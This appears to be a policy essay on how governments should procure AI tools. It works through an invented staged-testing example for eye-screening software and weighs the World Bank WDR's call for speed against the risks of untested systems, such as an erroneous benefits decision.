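Suppose a health ministry is considering eye-screening software that would cost $4 million a year nationwide. All the figures in this example are invented. Before seeing any results, the ministry writes down what would make it stop:

| Stage | Cost | Time | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 600 local photographs, 200 of them from patients with disease | $20,000 | 2 months | The software catches at least 85% of cases and clears at least 75% of healthy patients |
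| Pilot in 10 clinics | $150,000 | 4 months | At most 15% of photographs are unusable, and staff use the software for at least 80% of eligible patients |
| Randomised trial in 60 clinics | $600,000 | 12 months | The share of patients with disease who reach a specialist rises by at least 10 percentage points |
| National contract, renewed each year | $4 million a year | – | Every new version passes the first test, and attendance holds up |

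In the first test, the software has to count unreadable photographs as referrals. Otherwise a vendor could improve its score by rejecting difficult images.

The rules will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. With 200 photographs from patients with disease, software that truly catches 88 per cent of cases would fail the first test by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Software that catches only 80 per cent would pass about 5 per cent of the time. More photographs would reduce both risks.

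Testing also delays good tools, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many tools are bad. For example, the ministry might consider 12 tools with the same costs, of which six pass the first test, four pass the pilot and three pass the trial.

| | Buy all 12 now | Buy in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | – | $3.5 million |
| A year's fees for the nine tools that don't work | $36 million | – |
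| Delay for the three that do | – | 18 months each |

Buying in stages saves about $32.5 million but loses a combined four and a half years of use across the three good tools. Buying everything now is therefore better only if a good tool's yearly benefit exceeds its fee by more than $7.2 million. That requires a benefit of over $11 million a year, nearly three times the fee.

This calculation favors the ministry that buys before testing, because it assumes that the ministry finds out within a year, at no cost, which tools don't work and can cancel them. If the ministry had signed a three-year contract it couldn't cancel, a good tool would have to be worth about $27 million a year to justify buying before testing. The right to cancel is therefore most valuable to governments that want to move fast. The calculation also counts only the money wasted on a bad tool. If the tool could harm patients,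 testing first would be worth even more.

Rwanda already has rules for something similar. Its agencies can describe a public problem instead of specifying a product. Firms then compete in stages to solve it, and they keep the rights to what they build.

### Acting now or waiting

The first news coverage of the WDR led with the case for acting quickly. AFP's story in Asharq Al-Awsat opened with a warning that developing countries could be left behind. Fitzgerald reported the Bank's view that countries that fail to act could increase inequality in AI, concentrate market power and weaken trust in public institutions. In chapter 5, the World Bank team also argues that forgoing productivity gains would be costly because government spending averages 32 per cent of national output in emerging markets.

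The opposing argument is that weak states will buy untested products that their citizens can't refuse. The WDR itself contains much of the support for this argument. Chapter 9, on regulation, opens with a 67-year-old widow who lost her right to subsidised grain because a government AI system confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of similar cases. The WDR argues that the benefits of AI arrive slowly, because they depend on infrastructure and skills, while harm can spread as soon as a government uses a system at scale. It therefore recommends a precautionary approach, with safeguards in place from the start.

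People who put AI into clinics have similar worries. In April 2026, before the WDR came out, Last Mile Health warned in *AI in Service of Community Health* that without investment in local ownership, training and infrastructure, AI "will widen the gaps it aims to close". The organisation works with governments on community health and uses AI itself.

The two sides disagree less than they seemed to at the launch. The swift action that the World Bank asks for in its press release is on infrastructure, skills and institutions, and few critics would object to that. The disagreement is about the tools, and how quickly governments should adopt a tool depends on what happens to people when it is wrong. A patient can decline an eye photograph, and a ministry can stop a bad screening programme within weeks, so governments can reasonably try screening software early. Systems that decide who receives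 benefits should first have to pass a local test, because the widow had no choice about the system that judged her claim and lost her food while it was wrong. People also need a quick way to appeal to an official who can overrule the software.

Waiting has advantages too. Model prices have been falling and newer models are more capable, so next year's product may be better and cheaper. This is a reason to sign short contracts and, for some tools, to delay buying.

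But a ministry that waits for evidence depends on somebody else to produce it. The trial in the example above costs $600,000, and a small country might decide that its own benefit doesn't justify the expense, even if 50 other countries could use the result. If every country reasons this way, nobody runs the trial and they are all still waiting five years later. The World Bank team asks international institutions and donors to prioritize funding for such evaluations. The Bank is one of those institutions, and paying for trials whose results every government can use would address the shortage of evidence better than urging each government to hurry.
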